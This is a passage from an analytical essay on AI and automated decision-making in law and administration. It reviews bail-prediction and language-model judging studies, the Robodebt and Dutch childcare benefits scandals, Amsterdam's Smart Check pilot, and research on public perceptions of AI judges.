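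3. They compared the missed court dates among the remaining defendants with those among the people whom the stricter judges had released.

The model did better. In a wider simulation, it could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing missed dates. Judges had released almost half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. In the study's headline figures, "crime" is shorthand for failing to appear, although Coglianese and Lai cite the study as showing a possible reduction in crime.

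Part of the gain came from consistency alone. Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model that predicted the judges' decisions. Following it would have given better results than the judges did, because it reproduced their habits without their day-to-day variation.

The larger figures depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. A judge may have seen something in the courtroom that the records lack, such as a family willing to vouch for the defendant. The researchers tested how much such unrecorded information could matter and found that a good part of the gain remained. But the study was a simulation in which the model decided alone. When judges in Virginia received risk scores that they could ignore, reoffending did not clearly fall.

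Bail was also an unusually easy subject for such a comparison, because the law required judges to answer one factual question and the answer was usually known within months. Researchers cannot run the same test on whether the plumber's illness amounts to hardship. For questions of that kind, they have given models cases that human judges had already decided.

### Language models on cases that judges had decided

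Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant looked and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had done in the earlier experiment. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked.

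In January 2026 the same researchers published a second test, *Silicon Formalism*, which gave the newer GPT-5 a more ordinary problem that 61 federal judges had faced. A court has to choose which state's law applies to a car accident involving people from different states. Wyoming has a fixed rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies, while South Dakota uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the closest relationship to the case. The experiment treated the law of the state where both parties lived as the correct answer under South Dakota's standard, according to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*.

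Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech trade magazine's report on the paper, gives these results:

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, since there were only two possible answers. OpenAI released GPT-5 four months after GPT-4.1, so conclusions about what models cannot do in law go out of date quickly.

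The judges' score understates how well they decided. Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, but they accept that a judge may use the discretion in South Dakota's standard to avoid a bad result. This does not explain the judges' errors under Wyoming's rule, which allows no such discretion. But federal judges normally have clerks to research such technical points, and they have less reason to take care over a hypothetical case.

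University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner noted that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. He thinks good judging includes knowing when to soften a rule. The evidence that judges do this is weaker than he suggests, since neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party in the car accident experiment.

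### Law without equity

Katz and Zamir (2026) studied this rigidity on a larger scale in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They ran six experiments with short case descriptions and collected about 50,000 decisions from laypeople, lawyers, judges and three language models. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the case, but the models mostly did not. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed little, but asking the models to predict what a judge would do made them somewhat less rigid.

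The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and office instructions can be more subtle than "follow the law". The pattern would also matter less for the plumber, because his statute tells the office to cancel debts that cause hardship, and following it means looking at his circumstances. Rigidity is more dangerous where the rule is strict and an official would quietly make an exception, for example by accepting a form that arrived one day late because the applicant was in hospital.

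But models may also turn an open term into a strict rule. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's answers with those of 26 language models on 25 questions about what is "reasonable" in law. The answers were broadly similar, but the models' answers varied less, and the models occasionally applied a flexible standard as a strict rule. They also tended to favour the government and companies more than people did. If a tax office used such a model to decide requests against itself, the model would be slightly biased towards the office in every case.

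Consistency can also make a model look accurate when researchers have no independent measure of accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from three families of models with those of 123 retired judges in two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own, and the article suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

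Measuring distance from the judges' average sentence almost guarantees this result. Suppose five judges impose 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that always gives 8 years matches the average exactly without using any information about the defendant. If judges as a group are too lenient in rape cases, a program that reproduces their leniency still scores perfectly. The article concedes that the correct sentence is unknown. Its finding on consistency is sound, and consistency matters to a defendant who would otherwise have received 12 years.

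### Good reasons and wrong answers

A well-argued ruling is weak evidence that the model reached the right result. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had models analyse cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predict the outcome. Three people scored 60 of the analyses. How comprehensive the reasoning was had almost no correlation with whether the prediction matched the court's decision (0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match). The study was small, but it is relevant to any rule that accepts a machine's decision if the reasons are good, as Francaviglia's test would.

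*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models got 72 per cent of the facts right, but their legal reasoning was right less than 40 per cent of the time. The judges commented that a model's text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models would probably do much better, but the errors they still make could be just as hard to notice.

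A model may answer the same text consistently but change its answer when somebody rewords the text. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi put five legal questions to ChatGPT, each in 2,000 wordings, and the answers varied widely. A speaker at an event described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* concluded that models do not read legal texts as an ordinary reader would, because their design involves arbitrary choices. Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that using a model to interpret a legal text still involves discretion, because somebody has to choose the model and word the question.

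An office can reduce this variation by keeping the instructions constant, but it cannot control how applicants write. It could submit each request in several wordings and send the file to an official whenever the answers differ. This would catch some doubtful cases that a single answer would not reveal, and it costs very little compared with an official's time.

### Robodebt

Test results are weak evidence of what happens when a government automates badly. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only annual income. The scheme divided this by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

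In a simplified example, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then stops work and claims a student benefit for the second half. She correctly reports no income for that half. Her annual income is A$13,000, so the formula assigns her A$500 for every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and the department demands A$2,600 that she does not owe.

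*Accountability and justice*, a report from a Senate inquiry, estimated that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. It pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission linked at least three suicides to the scheme, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. It also estimated that the scheme had a net cost to the government of about A$565 million, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

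Robodebt's software, which was not a learning system, did its arithmetic correctly, but the income-averaging formula that people had told it to apply was faulty. Peter Whiteford, an expert who advised the commission, wrote in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging contradicted decades of Australian welfare policy. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, records that the scheme did not comply with the Social Security Act and quotes the commissioner's dismay at the "dishonesty and collusion" that kept the scheme's lack of legal basis hidden. An official with a calculator could have applied the same formula, and the scheme did begin with a manual phase in 2015, according to BTW Media.

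Automation made the damage much larger. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the department began sending as many notices in a week as it had previously sent in a year. According to the commission's report, quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023), there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the online system calculated debts and notified people. Before the scheme, staff had often asked employers for payslips, which would have cleared the student. The new process left her to find them herself.

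A reservation limited to discretionary powers would not have prevented any of this. Calculating an overpayment is a bound power, which both the German test and Ponce Solé's rule generally allow a machine to exercise. Ponce Solé's exception for cases that require a hearing would have helped more, as long as a website where people could correct their figures did not count as a hearing.

According to a chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023), external tribunals corrected only 0.05 per cent of the errors in Australia's Robodebt scheme, and the government "gamed" the review system. The people affected were often poor and did not understand the calculation. It took court cases to end the scheme. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, bringing total redress to about A$2.4 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout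 for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit automated decisions. It did not recommend keeping such decisions for officials. Where offices do automate, it recommended that they explain the process in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms so that experts can check them, and offer a clear path to review. It also recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback to managers. This supports keeping experienced people near the process even when the law gives them no discretion, since they are likely to be the first to notice that a formula is producing nonsense.

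It was also hard to settle who was responsible for the scheme, even though human beings were behind it. More than six years after the scheme ended, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its findings on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It heard its witnesses in private. People who defend human decisions because someone can answer for them should also consider how often that happens.

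### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A learning system played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to give applications a risk score, and it sent those with the highest scores to an official for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model learned from earlier applications and that one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The official received no information about why a score was high.

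This part of the harm came from the model, in that it brought suspicion on foreigners who would not have faced it under an evenly applied check. But people had chosen the nationality indicator, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that investigators had also used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud.

The worst harm came after the selection, when the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit from parents who could not prove that they had paid a small part of the childcare costs. A parent who had received 10,000 euros and lacked a receipt for 300 could have to repay all 10,000. The authority also treated many parents as fraudsters and refused them payment plans. A parliamentary committee described this as "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. By later counts, tens of thousands of parents were victims.

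Officials signed these decisions and judges upheld them. For years the country's highest administrative court read the statute as requiring full repayment, until it held in October 2019 that the authority could consider the parents' circumstances. Before that ruling the power counted as bound, so there was no discretion to reserve for humans. The scandal supports Ponce Solé's claim that authorities must weigh the individual case, but it gives much less support to the idea that they will do so if the decision stays with people.

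### A fair model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to learn from this. Its welfare department built a model, Smart Check, to help decide which social assistance applications to investigate for errors or fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on the model in June 2025. The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. They left out nationality and gender, and they used a type of model whose workings people could inspect.

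The first version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reduced this bias by giving some training cases more weight than others. In 2023 the city piloted the model for about three months on roughly 1,600 real applications, alongside the caseworkers' usual process. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often instead, and it did no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023.

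The city's policy was lawful and its developers were careful, so the failure was mostly due to the model and its data. A few thousand past investigations were probably too few to learn from, and they showed only what investigators had found among the people they chose to investigate. The aim was also partly at fault. An advisory council that included benefit recipients had objected to looking for suspects among people in need at all, and statistical correction would not have answered that objection.

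Amsterdam is also the best example of the comparison that Coglianese and Lai recommend, because the city tested the model against the people it would have assisted and accepted the result. Australia's government could have learned as much by checking a few hundred student files against payslips. However, Amsterdam's result concerns a small model from 2023, and another city with more data or a current language model might find the opposite.

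### How people rate human and AI judges

The public might not want an automated system even if it passed such a test. For *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia had about 6,000 people in the United States read descriptions of legal proceedings and rate how fair the proceedings were. The descriptions varied in whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the person affected could speak at a hearing, and whether that person could understand the decision.

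Participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge. They also gave higher ratings when there was a hearing and when the decision was understandable. Proceedings before an AI judge with both features could seem as fair as proceedings before a human judge with neither.

This result is useful to people who defend automation, but it compares a good machine procedure with a poor human one. A court would also gain by improving its human hearings. In practice, the choice depends on which of the two an authority can afford. The comparison is realistic if the alternative to an AI hearing is a form that a clerk rejects without a conversation.

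Gizem Yalcin and colleagues also found a preference for human judges in *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023). Participants accepted that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide. The paper reports two experiments with 1,822 participants and a meta-analysis of the team's own studies, which covered 3,039. Trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases, while technical complexity mattered less. This fits the intuition that a person should make the decision about the child and a machine can issue the speeding fine.

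Other experiments show less resistance. Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020) presented decisions in the media, health and justice to 958 people in the Netherlands. The participants were worried about automated decisions in general, but when they rated specific ones, they often judged the AI as good as human experts or better. People's general views may therefore be a poor guide to how they would react to a particular decision.

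Surveys suggest that people want protection more than a ban. In a British survey of about 4,000 adults, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in 2023, 62 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 59 per cent said the same of clear procedures for appealing to a human being against an AI decision. In a repeat survey of about 3,500 people, reported in 2025, the share choosing laws and regulation rose to 72 per cent. Austria's new law offers appeal to a human being, while a reservation goes further and keeps the decision itself for one. But the respondents had not yet had to appeal, and few of those caught up in Robodebt managed to.

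This evidence is limited because participants in the experiments read about somebody else's case or imagined their own, and had nothing to lose. Chen and Yalcin and their colleagues also collected their data before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when most people had never talked to a capable AI. Many people now ask a chatbot about their legal problems before they ask a lawyer. The preference for human judges may have weakened since, or the errors people have seen may have strengthened it. New experiments are needed to find out.

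### Feeling fairly treated and being fairly treated

The American psychologist Tom Tyler has shown over several decades that people care about how an authority reaches a decision as well as the outcome. They are more likely to accept an unfavourable decision and obey the law if they have a chance to speak and the official seems neutral and treats them with respect. Authorities therefore have a practical reason to make procedures feel fair.

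The feeling of having been treated fairly can be wrong in both directions. The plumber might talk to a kind official for half an hour, leave satisfied, and then be refused because she misread his certificates. Or a program might read them correctly and grant his request in a second, and he might still feel that nobody had taken him seriously. He can judge whether someone listened, but usually not whether the office weighed his illness as it weighed other people's, because he never sees their files. A Colombian asylum seeker in Miami could not have known from her own hearing that another judge in the same court granted most such claims.

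Language models widen this gap. An office can tell one to write every refusal in a warm tone and name the applicant's difficulties, at almost no cost and without improving any decisions. If a legislature then judged the system by satisfaction surveys, it would reward the tone. The surveys should at least separate refused applicants from successful ones, since successful applicants tend to be content with most procedures.

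The positions on the reservation need different evidence. Ponce Solé's duty of care concerns how people are actually treated, so surveys of whether applicants prefer human officials or machines would neither support nor refute his rule. He needs evidence that officials weigh individual circumstances better than current systems do, and the experiments so far provide only part of it. Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision also depends on how good the decisions actually are, so he needs the kind of test Amsterdam ran.

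Coglianese's proposal needs evidence that the system decides well and that people feel heard by staff who cannot change the outcome. The experiments on hearings do not test his arrangement, because the judge who listened also made the decision.

For Gallone, and for Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, what counts is who judges, so neither accuracy nor satisfaction can settle whether a human or a machine should decide. Posner put a similar view more lightly in his lecture, saying that when a case is evenly balanced, he wants a person to toss the coin so that people can dispute the result. Surveys can show how many people share such views, but not whether they are correct.

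Perceived fairness matters most for an argument that legal scholars mostly leave aside. On this argument, a democracy may keep some decisions for people simply because its citizens want it to. This is a legitimate reason, and it doesn't require evidence that officials decide better. But it makes the reservation depend on public opinion, which may change as people get used to automated decisions. The public's preference for human judges can also harm people outside the majority, such as a refugee whom the strict judge in Miami refused but an automated system would have recognised.
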